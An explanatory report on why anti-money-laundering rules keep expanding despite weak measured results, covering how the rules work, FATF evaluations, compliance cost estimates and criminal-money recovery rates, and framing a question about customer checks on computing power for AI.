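# Why anti-money-laundering rules keep expanding despite weak measured results, and whether customer checks on computing power would follow

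## How anti-money-laundering rules are supposed to reduce crime

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are laws that make private firms identify their customers, watch transactions and report suspicions, so that criminals cannot easily use the proceeds of their crimes. Banks do most of this work, but governments have extended the duties to casinos, car dealers, jewellers, pawnbrokers and many other trades. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that writes American AML rules and receives the reports. Its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* describes the three steps that laundering typically takes. In placement, the criminal puts dirty money into the financial system. In layering, he moves it between accounts until the trail is hard to follow. In integration, he brings it back as what looks like ordinary wealth.

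Governments have mostly widened anti-money-laundering rules for fifty years, while the measured results have stayed weak. Judge and Kashyap, in *Anti-Money Laundering*, their 2024 review of the American system, concluded that it is clearly better than having no rules, but that it is expensive and seems far from effective. The reasons it keeps growing matter outside banking too, because there are now proposals to put a duty like banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks on companies that sell large-scale computing power for AI. The proposed duty is called compute KYC.

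### From a new account to a confiscation order

When a cocaine wholesaler who also owns a restaurant applies for a business account at an American bank, the bank asks for proof of identity and address. It also asks for the name of the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and about the business itself, because it has to know what revenue would be normal. If the answers don't make sense, the bank should refuse the account. In theory, some criminals will not apply because they would have to answer these questions.

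This customer passes, because the restaurant is real. He starts paying in drug money along with the takings. Any cash transaction above $10,000 produces an automatic report to the Treasury, suspicious or not, so he keeps each deposit at $9,000. Splitting deposits to dodge the report has been a crime in its own right since 1986, and bank software looks for it. The manual for American bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives sample filters: cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, say, or deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law underneath all this.)

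A match produces an alert for an employee to review. Inheritances and house sales can set off alerts too. The employee compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the restaurant, then closes the alert or passes it to a person or committee with the power to decide. If the sums reach $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve laundering or another crime, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. The bank does not have to establish that anyone committed a crime. FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement and calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when its review finds the activity suspicious, not from the alert. It must not tell the customer about the report, and federal law shields it from civil suits over the report.

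Filing a report does not by itself stop the customer's transactions. The account can stay open, and the police sometimes ask the bank to keep it open. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and other regulators told banks they did not have to run a separate review of a customer after filing, which many banks had come to treat as compulsory. In Austria, Germany, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, by contrast, a report automatically froze the account for several days while a prosecutor decided whether to open a case, according to *Money Laundering* (Levi and Reuter, 2006).

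FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects such reports. Agents at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the tax service and elsewhere search its database to open new cases or add to existing ones. If prosecutors charge the restaurateur, the government can seize his money, which means holding it. Keeping it permanently requires confiscation (called forfeiture in American law), which normally follows a conviction. Even then, the government may collect less than the court orders. Levi and Reuter report that in 1998 British courts made 136 confiscation orders in non-drug cases, and the state collected £6 million, less than half the amount ordered. Figures for "recovered" money are therefore ambiguous unless they are labelled as money seized, ordered confiscated or collected.

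### Taking the money, catching the people, spoiling the profit

The simplest intended effect is confiscation, which punishes the offender, provides money for victims or the state, and stops local dealers from being seen to live well. European police officers have told researchers that losing assets hurts offenders more than prison does, at least at European sentence lengths, though Levi and Reuter note that nobody had verified this on a large sample. But the state can take only what the offender has kept, and Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, point to considerable evidence that all but elite offenders spend most of their proceeds straight away.

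Reports can also help to catch people, above all those who take no direct part in the underlying crime. A drug boss who never handles drugs may still have handled the money, and so may a professional helper. In one case, a senior executive at the Bank of New York and her husband laundered billions of dollars for Russians who were evading tax or hiding criminal earnings, and the couple had no other link to crime. How much this helps depends on what the police could have done anyway. A separate laundering offence adds little if the evidence that proves it would also have proved the drug dealing or the fraud. It adds more if the report gave the police their first lead, or if bank records were the only evidence that would stand up in court.

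The most ambitious claim is that AML rules prevent some crime by making it less profitable. Levi and Reuter give the example of a high-level dealer who sells cocaine for $10,000 a kilogram and takes in $10 million a year, which in a competitive market just covers his costs and risks. AML rules make his cash harder to use, so he has to pay a launderer 10 percent. The remaining $9 million isn't enough, so he raises his price. (He would have to charge about $11,100 a kilogram to keep $10,000 after the launderer's fee.) The increase raises retail prices, and users, even addicted ones, buy less.

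The 10 percent is an illustrative assumption. The real effect depends on how much AML rules raise the price of laundering and how much offending falls as a result. There are reasons to doubt that either is large. Levi and Reuter found signs that most launderers are the offenders themselves, who pay no fee but still face some trouble and risk. Criminals who make less than perhaps $50,000 a year hardly need to launder money. Laundering skills are also common enough that jailing a few hundred launderers would not reduce the supply much, though it might raise the fee.

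When someone decides against a crime because the money would be too hard to use, that decision leaves no record, unlike a confiscation or a conviction. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred criminals very well would capture little money, so judged on seizures alone it would look much like one that did nothing.

### How the scope grew

Judge and Kashyap describe the history of anti-money-laundering rules as "a largely one-way ratchet". Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly with tax evasion and foreign bank accounts in mind. It has never raised the $10,000 reporting threshold, so inflation alone brings more transactions under the law every year. In 1986, during the war on drugs, Congress made laundering itself a federal crime. Three years later, again because of drugs, the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body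 that writes the international standard. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress and the FATF added terrorist financing. This reversed the original logic, since the money may be lawful and the crime is still to come. The sums are also tiny. Levi and Reuter put the direct cost of the Madrid bombing of 2004 and the London bombings of July 2005 at not much more than $10,000 in total. The FATF added the financing of weapons proliferation in its 2012 revision. The US Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 ordered FinCEN to build a database of beneficial owners, but FinCEN has since exempted domestic companies from reporting to it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the exemption is permanent from August 2026. American firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022.

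### How the FATF grades a country

The FATF began with eleven members and no standing in international law. Much of its power comes from the mutual evaluation, a review of one country by assessors from other countries and international bodies. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process that takes up to 18 months. The FATF's president appoints the assessors, and the country under review has no say. The assessors first spend about four months reviewing the country's laws, and grade it on each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Then they visit the country and ask for evidence that the laws work in practice. The FATF calls this second part effectiveness and now treats it as the main one. It covers eleven outcomes, each graded on a scale from high to low.

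The country bears the burden of proof throughout. It can comment on the draft and argue with the assessors in person, but the assessors decide which grades to propose. The full membership then meets and can overrule a proposed grade only by consensus, and the country itself does not vote. The current round began in 2024 and has a six-year cycle, with three years for a country to fix the problems the assessors found. The rules for this round are set out in FATF (2022), which was amended as recently as June 2026.

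Under the April 2022 text of its procedures, the FATF places a country in "enhanced follow-up", a closer form of monitoring, if it receives a single non-compliant grade or a single low grade for effectiveness (FATF, 2022). The FATF refers a country to the group that prepares its public lists if the country receives fifteen grades of partially compliant or worse, or low effectiveness grades on six of the eleven outcomes.

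Rich countries also fall short. FATF (2026) evaluated the United States after a visit in March 2026, a year after a FinCEN interim rule first exempted domestic companies from ownership reporting. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the assessors gave the country a low rating for transparency about company ownership and that it went into enhanced follow-up. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that they also found gaps in the regulation of professionals outside finance. The FATF made much the same two criticisms in its previous US evaluation, in 2016. The obvious way to get a better grade in these areas is to put more companies or professions under the rules.

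Falling short of the FATF's standards has so far brought the United States only embarrassment and paperwork, but it can put a weaker economy on one of the FATF's lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix named deficiencies by a deadline under extra monitoring. In June 2026 the list had 22 jurisdictions, including Angola and Yemen, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that in October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform. The "black list" holds Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter customer checks to business with Burma.

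Most of the damage reaches a country through banks. FinCEN tells American firms to consider the FATF's position on these countries when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Large international banks hold accounts for smaller foreign banks and clear their dollar payments. When a country gets a poor grade, Halliday and colleagues explain, those large banks may charge more for the service because their own regulators demand extra checks, or may refuse to serve whole sectors of the country's economy, a practice known as de-risking. Blacklisting also makes raising capital abroad more expensive. Even the prospect of criticism can prompt a government to act. Germany was in no real danger of being listed, but it sent a delegation to Washington to dispute a critical draft with the International Monetary Fund,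 which had written it.

### Two ideas from political economy

Foreign pressure explains some of the growth in AML rules, but not why the United States, which exported them, kept adding to its own. Two general ideas about how policies survive may help explain that.

Policies tend to survive when a few people gain a lot from them and many people each lose a little. Suppose a tariff on sugar costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and passes the whole billion dollars to 5,000 growers. Each grower gains $200,000, which is a strong reason to hire a lobbyist, while no household will spend an afternoon fighting over $10. The tariff can last for decades even if almost everyone would be better off without it.

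The other idea, which political scientists call policy feedback, is that a policy can create its own supporters. Suppose a state introduces yearly safety inspections for cars, though no particular group had asked for them. Garages buy test equipment and hire inspectors. Ten years later, when the legislature holds a hearing on whether the inspections prevent accidents, the garages defend them and probably propose extending them to motorcycles. Unlike the growers, who were there before the tariff, the inspection trade exists because of the policy it defends. A self-reinforcing coalition consists of groups that a policy creates or strengthens and that then press for it to continue or grow.

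A policy can fit either pattern and still be useful. The garages, for example, may be right about the accidents. AML rules may not fit either pattern, though there is a hint of feedback in Halliday and colleagues' remark that AML measures can strengthen financial intelligence units when those units seek other agencies' support for a more compliant system.

Anyone judging AML rules, or a regime with the same design, needs answers to these questions. The order matters because it makes little sense to ask who keeps a policy in place before asking whether it works.

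1. What does compliance cost?
2. How much criminal money does the state recover in return?
3. What good do the rules do that seizures do not show?
4. Does the fear of penalties give investigators better information, or only more reports?
5. Who gains and who pays when the rules widen?
6. Do governments treat evidence of failure as a reason to widen them further?
7. Where has expansion stopped, and what stopped it?
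8. What would customer checks on computing power require, and of whom?
9. Would those checks attract the same kind of supporters?

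## Counting what compliance costs

Estimates of what AML compliance costs American financial firms range from a few billion dollars a year to about sixty billion. Banks usually don't disclose their costs, so every estimate relies on a sample or on assumed working hours, and on a choice about which costs to count.

### How to build an estimate

The most careful method is to price a bank's compliance work task by task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, did this for eleven banks and credit unions in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It estimated the staff time each legal duty took in 2018, including that of tellers and branch managers, and added the cost of software and outside contractors. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a credit union with less than $50 million in assets to about $21 million at a bank with more than $100 billion. On average, customer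 checks and reporting each accounted for a little over a quarter of the cost.

GAO picked its eleven banks for their variety, so their costs may not be typical of thousands of other banks, and GAO doesn't claim they are. The estimate also depends on what is counted, even within one bank. GAO put one bank's cost at about $15 million, while the bank's own AML department had a budget of about $13 million. The budget covered office space, computer depreciation and travel, which GAO left out, while GAO counted tellers and branch managers, who were on other budgets. GAO also left out sanctions work and fines. Federal fines and forfeitures for AML violations came to about $5.2 billion between 2009 and 2015. These are a cost to the banks but mostly not to the country, because the money goes to the government.

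Costs per SAR from this kind of study should be interpreted with care. The eleven banks spent between about $300 and $18,000 per SAR. Filling in and filing the form accounted for only about 7 percent of the reporting cost. The rest went mainly to monitoring accounts and investigating alerts, and few alerts lead to a report. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs.

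Government agencies often multiply hours by a wage instead. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, estimated that one of its own surveys would take 15,424 hours at $140.65 an hour, or about $2.2 million. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the hours are an assumption. For a similar survey of firms other than banks, FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) assumed eight hours from each of 279,715 firms, although answering was voluntary and FinCEN called eight hours a high estimate. FinCEN's official estimate of the hours needed for each SAR, by contrast, is probably too low. Two bank trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House Association (2025), told the FDIC that 15 large banks had reported far more hours per SAR.

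The best-known totals come from surveys of compliance managers. In outline, a research firm asks a sample of them what their employers spend, takes an average for each size of firm and multiplies it by the number of such firms. The totals therefore depend heavily on whether a few very large banks respond. Suppose twenty large banks answer, and nineteen spend $25 million each while one spends $600 million, both realistic figures for American banks of different sizes. The average is about $54 million. If the largest bank doesn't answer, the average is $25 million, and the estimated national total for large banks drops by more than half.

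### The LexisNexis totals

LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells data and software that financial firms use for compliance, so its surveys measure the market for its own products. This gives the company a commercial reason to prefer large numbers, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

Judge and Kashyap repeat the commonly cited worldwide totals from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, $214 billion for 2020 and $274 billion for 2022. The first date seems to be wrong, because the company's own announcement, carried by Finextra, gives $213.9 billion for 2021 and $180.9 billion for 2020. The next edition (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2023) put the total at $206.1 billion. The samples are larger than GAO's but still small for a worldwide projection, with 898 respondents in an early edition, 1,015 in 2021 and 1,181 in 2023.

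The total fell by about a quarter, from $274 billion to $206 billion, yet the company's 2023 headlines were about rising costs, and nearly all the firms surveyed said their costs had gone up in the previous twelve months. If they were right, lower spending can hardly explain the drop. The figure for the United States and Canada also rose, from $56.7 billion in Future Nexus' *Financial crime compliance a $57B task* (2022) to $61 billion in Georgia CEO's *Study Reveals Annual Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Totals $61 Billion* (2024). If those figures are parts of the world totals, spending everywhere else fell by a third in about a year. A change in the sample, the method of projection or exchange rates is a likelier explanation, though it is unclear which. Because the total can change by $68 billion without a visible cause, the series is a poor guide to trends.

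The totals also cover more than AML, because "financial crime compliance" in these surveys includes sanctions monitoring, which means checking customers and payments against lists of people, firms and countries under government restrictions. The respondents work for insurers, investment firms and asset managers as well as banks. The 2022 total for the United States and Canada is based on 121 respondents in the first country and 29 in the second. Even so, figures of this size have become standard in arguments about AML. The researcher Ronald Pol used a similar figure, $300 billion a year, when he compared costs with the criminal money recovered.

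### Lower figures from other researchers

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, also has a reason to prefer a high number, but its figures are much lower. In 2018 it surveyed 19 members, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Together they spent about $2.4 billion on AML compliance and employed over 14,000 people in it. According to GAO's summary, the median was $600 million a year at banks with at least $500 billion in assets and $24.8 million at those with $50 billion to $200 billion. The smaller median is close to GAO's own figures of $15 million and $21 million for the two largest banks it studied.

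For smaller banks, GAO cites a 2017 survey of 611 community banks by the Federal Reserve and the state bank supervisors. It put AML costs at about $1.2 billion a year for all American banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Adding the 19 large banks brings the total to $3.6 billion. That is a minimum, because it leaves out the banks in between, the large banks that did not take part, credit unions and every firm that isn't a bank.

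In 2016 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that objects to the rules on privacy grounds, tried to estimate compliance costs for the whole financial sector. It took the government's official figures for the hours spent on 13 AML duties, priced them at $62 an hour and got $1.5 billion. It then assumed that 10 to 20 percent of the country's 257,000 compliance officers worked full time on AML, which added between $3.2 billion and $6.4 billion. The total of $4.7 billion to $7.9 billion depends heavily on that assumed percentage and on the official hours, which banks say are too low.

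The LexisNexis figure for the United States and Canada in 2022 is about sixteen times the $3.6 billion floor. Some of the gap comes from including Canada and more types of firm, and from five years of growth. Sanctions work probably explains little of it, at least judging by figures from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 19 large banks counted that work separately and spent roughly $173 million on it, equal to about 7 percent of their AML spending. The rest of the gap is hard to explain as real spending.

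Some evidence points to higher numbers. The compliance director of one major international bank told Halliday and colleagues that his bank alone spent roughly $2 billion a year on AML standards, nearly as much as the 19 American banks combined. He was guessing, and his bank operates in many countries. A 2017 survey by Refinitiv, another seller of technology to banks, found that 139 globally active American firms spent an average of $93 million each on customer checks. That comes to about $13 billion, not counting transaction monitoring. By comparison, the largest bank in GAO's study spent $12 million on customer checks.

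All these figures are for financial firms, so they leave out the policy's costs to police, regulators and customers. In their 2004 book *Chasing Dirty Money*, Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman roughly estimated the cost to the whole American economy, divided among government, companies and the general public. Fifteen years later, Halliday and colleagues, including Reuter, knew of no newer or better estimate. The rules have grown so much since the book appeared that its figures are outdated, but its method is still useful.

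### What banks would spend anyway

A bank that lends to someone using a stolen identity may never get its money back, so it would check identities even if no law required it to. The total cost of compliance includes those checks. The marginal cost is only what the bank would stop spending if the law were repealed, and that is the figure to compare with the law's benefits.

Banks find it hard to separate the cost of AML from the cost of other work, such as preventing fraud. In *Banterra Bank's Response to FDIC's Survey of the Costs of AML/CFT Compliance*, May (2025) says that Banterra, a community bank with more than $3 billion in assets, uses the same employees and software for fraud and AML. (CFT stands for countering the financing of terrorism.) The trade groups said much the same about the tools that banks use for both AML and sanctions. Assigning half of an analyst's salary to AML could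 overstate what AML adds to the bank's costs, because the bank might need the analyst for fraud work anyway.

GAO's cases suggest that banks would sometimes do much of the work behind an expensive report even without the law. The small bank with the highest cost per SAR filed two in 2018, and each took about 80 hours. Both were about possible fraud involving older customers, which a decent bank might well have looked into anyway. The bank with the lowest cost per SAR mostly reported customers who had split their cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Those reports took less than two hours each, but they existed only because of the law, since customers would have had no reason to split their deposits without its threshold.

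Compliance costs are easier to isolate when the law changes. From May 2018, American banks had to identify the beneficial owners of companies that opened accounts. One small credit union in GAO's sample opened a single such account that year and spent under $100 preparing for the rule. The largest bank in the sample opened over 36,000 and spent about $3.7 million, or roughly $100 per account, including new systems and training for some 4,000 people. Much of that spending was one-off, so the cost per account should be lower in later years. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of the AML rules as a whole in this way.

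American regulators have recently started to ask firms directly about their compliance costs. The FDIC proposed a survey of banks in September 2025 and requested a second round of comments in January 2026, according to Orrick's *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). The draft form asked for direct costs in 2024, the share due to sanctions, and spending on fighting financial crime beyond what the law requires. FinCEN also proposed a survey in September 2025, for casinos, jewellers, money transmitters and other non-banks. By April 2026 the Treasury had reduced FinCEN's survey to a pilot with money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers. Trade associations will distribute the forms, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026).

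No results from either survey appear to have been published yet. Both surveys are voluntary, and both agencies have said that the answers may support deregulation. Firms with high costs therefore have much more reason to respond than firms with low costs, so the results will probably overstate typical costs. The trade groups also objected that a single year is a poor sample because compliance budgets vary a lot from year to year.

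### Costs outside the compliance budget

Banks don't pay customers for their time, so no bank's books include it. GAO found that bank staff needed about half an hour to collect and review the information for a personal account, and over an hour for a business account. No comparable figure exists for customers' time. But one bank GAO studied opened more than 500,000 accounts in 2018. If each new customer spent ten extra minutes on AML questions and valued their time at $30 an hour, that time would be worth $2.5 million, a sixth of what the bank spent on compliance.

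Refusing customers makes compliance look cheaper. Ten of the eleven banks GAO reviewed had held down AML costs by turning away some kinds of business. At least six would not open accounts for money services businesses, and one small bank decided against a branch near a college campus because monitoring the international students would cost too much. Each refusal lowers the bank's compliance costs but shifts the burden to someone who no longer has an account. One credit union with 38 staff instead kept its money services customers, filed 17,691 cash reports in 2018, and charged those customers a monthly fee.

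This is called de-risking, and it is common. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 banks with money transmitters as customers closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Often the cost of compliance had made the account unprofitable, or the customer had not supplied the information the bank needed. In an earlier survey, GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 points) had closed accounts because of AML risk. According to Sanneh's *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds* (2026), GAO reported in September 2026 that banks still see AML compliance as a major barrier to serving cannabis businesses.

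Anti-money-laundering rules can affect people far from the banks that apply them, as happened in Somalia. Somalis abroad send home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country receives in humanitarian aid, and up to 40 percent of families receive some of it. Much of the money goes through money transmitters, which need accounts at ordinary banks. Halliday and colleagues describe how, around 2012, banks in Britain, the United States and Australia began to worry that some of it might reach the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The transmitters knew little about who collected the money in Somalia. Checking which transmitters could be trusted would have been expensive, so the banks closed the accounts of all those that served the country.

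The $1.3 billion is the total flow at risk. There is no good estimate of the actual loss, which consists of higher fees, delays and money that never arrived. If the closures had added five percentage points to the cost of sending money, families would have lost $65 million a year. Some of the payments moved to hawalas, informal networks in which dealers pay out on each other's word and settle later through trade or cash. For many families that was far better than nothing, but it left banks and police less able to see the payments, contrary to the purpose of the rules.

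Compliance also weighs more on small firms. It took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions GAO studied and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. The difference came from duties that cost about the same whatever the firm's size, not from checks on new accounts, which cost $7 or $8 per account at the two smallest credit unions and $44 at the largest bank. In 2018, for example, FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of suspects to look for in their records. Most banks had software that checked each list in an hour or less. One credit union, with seven trained employees, looked up every name by hand, which took about eight hours a list, or more than five working weeks over the year, and made up about a third of its AML costs.

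Poor countries have a similar problem. A government has to set up a financial intelligence unit, train police and judges, and spend scarce lawmaking time on rules that other countries want. Mauritius, with 1.3 million people, had 25 positions in its unit, about twice as many per head as Canada's unit, which has 350 staff. A mutual evaluation can cost the country under review $1 million, and the International Monetary Fund has put its own costs at more than $300,000 per assessment. Such sums are minor for a rich country, but in a poor one the officials who do this work might otherwise have been supervising banks for solvency or collecting taxes.

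### Low, middle and high figures

There are almost no other global estimates to compare with those from LexisNexis. A senior researcher at an international financial institution privately told Halliday and colleagues that AML might have cost $1 trillion or more in its first thirty years, though Halliday and colleagues advise scepticism about the number. A total of $1 trillion spread evenly over thirty years is about $33 billion a year. The four LexisNexis totals for 2020 to 2023 add up to nearly $900 billion, so both sources can be right only if costs rose very sharply after 2019.

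American costs have probably risen since the low and middle estimates below were made, because firms now file far more reports. The true figure is therefore probably above the middle row, but none of the independent studies supports a figure anywhere near $61 billion. Every row shows total cost, so the marginal cost is lower by an unknown amount. None includes customers' time or the harm from closed accounts.

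| Estimate | Yearly cost | What it rests on | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, United States | $3.6 billion | Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large banks, plus the official survey of community banks, about 2017 | Good as a floor; it leaves out mid-sized banks, credit unions and all non-banks |
| Middle, United States | $4.7–7.9 billion | Heritage Foundation, official hours times a wage plus an assumed share of compliance officers, 2016 | Right order of magnitude at best; the assumed share drives the result |
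| High, United States and Canada | $61 billion | LexisNexis survey, as reported by Georgia CEO in 2024 | A ceiling; the seller of the products did the measuring, and sanctions work is included |
| Low, world | $33 billion | One researcher's private guess of $1 trillion, spread over thirty years | Very little; it also averages in early years when the rules were light |
| High, world | $274 billion | LexisNexis total for 2022, as cited by Judge and Kashyap | A ceiling; the next edition was a quarter lower |

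## Comparing the cost with the criminal money recovered

The best-known comparison of what AML rules cost with what they recover comes from a 2020 paper by Ronald Pol, a former lawyer with a doctorate on AML policy, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment? Together, we can fix it*. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the main passage. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1 percent. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, at least a hundred times the amount intercepted. Governments also collect about $8 billion a year from them in penalties, which hardly changes the ratio. The post concluded that governments should scrap the key laws rather than try to fix them.

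All three large numbers are estimates. The ratio of cost to money recovered is most sensitive to the smallest, the money recovered. An extra $3 billion recovered would halve the ratio, while taking $100 billion off the cost would reduce it by only a third.

### Where the three numbers come from

The $300 billion estimate is close to the LexisNexis survey totals and has the same problems. Pol doesn't insist on the figure. In a 2021 interview on the Stephan Livera Podcast, *The ineffectiveness of AML*, he put the cost at three or four hundred billion dollars a year, depending on the analysis, and said he was less concerned with cost-effectiveness than with whether the rules have any effect on crime.

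The $3 trillion probably derives from a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) pooled earlier studies and estimated criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of world output, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. The same percentage of an $83 trillion world economy, roughly its size in the late 2010s, is $3 trillion. The range is wide, from 2.3 to 5.5 percent, because the earlier studies came from academics, companies, campaign groups and international bodies that did not all count the same crimes.

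The $3 billion comes from Pietschmann and Walker, who used US government data on 62 countries. Of these, 38 had seized a total of about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available. They divided this total by $1.6 trillion, their estimate of the criminal money available for laundering through the financial system, and got 0.2 percent. This is the most widely quoted estimate of the interdiction rate, which is the share of estimated criminal money that authorities seize or confiscate.

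Pol said in the interview that the UN's data, combined with later work by the EU police agency Europol, point to 0.1 percent. He didn't explain the calculation, but Europol estimated that about half of what the authorities seize ends in confiscation, and half of 0.2 percent is 0.1 percent. Applying 0.1 percent to $3 trillion gives $3 billion. If Pol arrived at the $3 billion this way, it is an old rate multiplied by an updated guess about the size of world crime, not a count of money recovered.

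### What the UN figure leaves out

North American authorities seized more than 80 percent of the $3.1 billion in the UN total, which leaves about $600 million for the rest of the world. Yet Europol later estimated seizures in the EU alone at €2.4 billion a year. Part of the gap arises because the UN total covers seizures connected with money laundering, while Europol's covers criminal assets in general. But the UN total is also best read as a minimum, because 24 of the 62 countries contributed nothing to it and most other countries were not in the data.

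American figures raise the same doubt. In *Ron Pol details his research*, an article about an earlier study, Pol notes that the United States forfeited between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion in 2014, according to the FATF's evaluation of the country. That is about 50 percent more than his later figure for the whole world. Europol's estimate of EU confiscations adds €1.2 billion, or about $1.6 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Together, the United States and the EU took about $6 billion, which lowers the ratio of costs to money recovered from 100 to 1 to about 50 to 1, even without counting confiscations elsewhere. In the podcast interview, Pol gave an even lower interdiction rate, 0.05 percent, as his latest result. Applied to $3 trillion, that rate gives $1.5 billion, about a third of what the United States alone forfeited in 2014.

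The UN study's broader claim, that authorities seize much less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds, is better supported than its 0.2 percent estimate. Dividing the $3.1 billion seized by the low and high estimates of all criminal proceeds gives between 0.1 and 0.23 percent. Counting only the $580 billion that transnational crime makes available for laundering gives about 0.5 percent. Pietschmann and Walker contrast this with drugs, where authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. They ask whether launderers are that much smarter than traffickers, and mostly blame countries that don't carry out the rules they have signed up to. Drugs may also be easier to seize because they are bulky and have to cross borders, while the proceeds can be spent the same day.

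### How Europol arrived at 1.1 percent

The European figure comes from a survey, Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Europol asked national asset recovery offices, the agencies that trace criminal property, for the value of what their countries had seized and confiscated from 2010 to 2014. Twenty-five of the 28 member states replied. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for seizures but only 15 for confiscations, often because the courts did not tell them how cases had ended.

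Some offices had sent Europol accumulated totals instead of yearly amounts, so it could not just add up the answers. It averaged each office's figures, dropped the highest and lowest offices, and expressed the average of the rest as a share of their countries' GDP. It then assumed that the same share held across the EU, which put seizures at €2.4 billion a year (0.018 percent of GDP) and confiscations at €1.2 billion (0.009 percent). For criminal proceeds it used €110 billion, an estimate of the EU's illicit markets from Transcrime, a research institute. By this estimate, authorities seized 2.2 percent of the proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent.

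Leaving out the office with the highest figure each year greatly lowered the estimated confiscation rate. In every year of the survey, that figure was at least €1.4 billion confiscated, more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. These figures may be totals accumulated over several years. If they are yearly amounts, they average €2.2 billion, and including them would raise the confiscation rate to about 3 percent.

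Europol's rate is more than five times the UN's, largely because it rests on a lower estimate of criminal proceeds. That estimate, from Transcrime, is 0.9 percent of GDP, a quarter of the UN's 3.6 percent. With the UN's percentage, the EU's confiscation rate would be about 0.25 percent, so the gap doesn't show that European police are five times better at finding money. In a footnote, Europol instead attributes the difference to having compared confiscations with all proceeds, while the UN used only the laundered part. But that should have made Europol's rate lower, because all proceeds are a larger sum.

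Before his worldwide comparison, Pol calculated interdiction rates for individual countries from their own data in *Uncomfortable truths* (2018). The rates ranged from 0.1 percent to 3.3 percent. New Zealand had the highest rate, but the calculation for it left out important kinds of criminal income. Pol called the rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness and admitted that some of the data were poorly substantiated.

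### Newer official figures

More recent European figures are higher in euros but similar as a percentage. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO, 2024) put seizures in the EU at €4.1 billion a year and called this less than 2 percent of organised crime's proceeds in the "best case". That implies proceeds above €205 billion. EUbusiness, citing Europol data, puts the proceeds at €139 billion or more, which would make the rate as high as 2.9 percent. European ministers have since spoken of a "confiscation rate" below 2 percent, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. If they meant the same estimate, the figure covers seizures, and the share finally confiscated would be lower.

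The FATF has recently made asset recovery a priority, but it offers no worldwide recovery rate. Its *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) acknowledges that countries have recovered only a small percentage of criminal proceeds. In its announcement of the guidance, the FATF (2025) referred readers to Interpol and UNODC for figures, and reported that more than 80 percent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets. *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role*, in the trade publication Compliance Week, attributes to the FATF a finding that authorities intercept 1 to 2 percent of a $4 trillion black economy, but the FATF's announcement contains no such figure. That share would be $40 billion to $80 billion a year, many times any total based on an actual count.

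### Nobody knows how much criminal money there is

Every interdiction rate depends on a guess about total criminal proceeds, because criminals don't report what they earn. Europol's report uses Peter Reuter's phrase "mythical numbers" for many of the published estimates. The total also depends on which crimes are counted. Including tax evasion makes it much larger, and leaving out domestic fraud and theft makes it much smaller. American forfeitures in 2014 were about 1.2 percent of the $364 billion that Pol used as the country's criminal proceeds, but that $364 billion covers only drugs and financial crime, not tax evasion, people smuggling or corruption.

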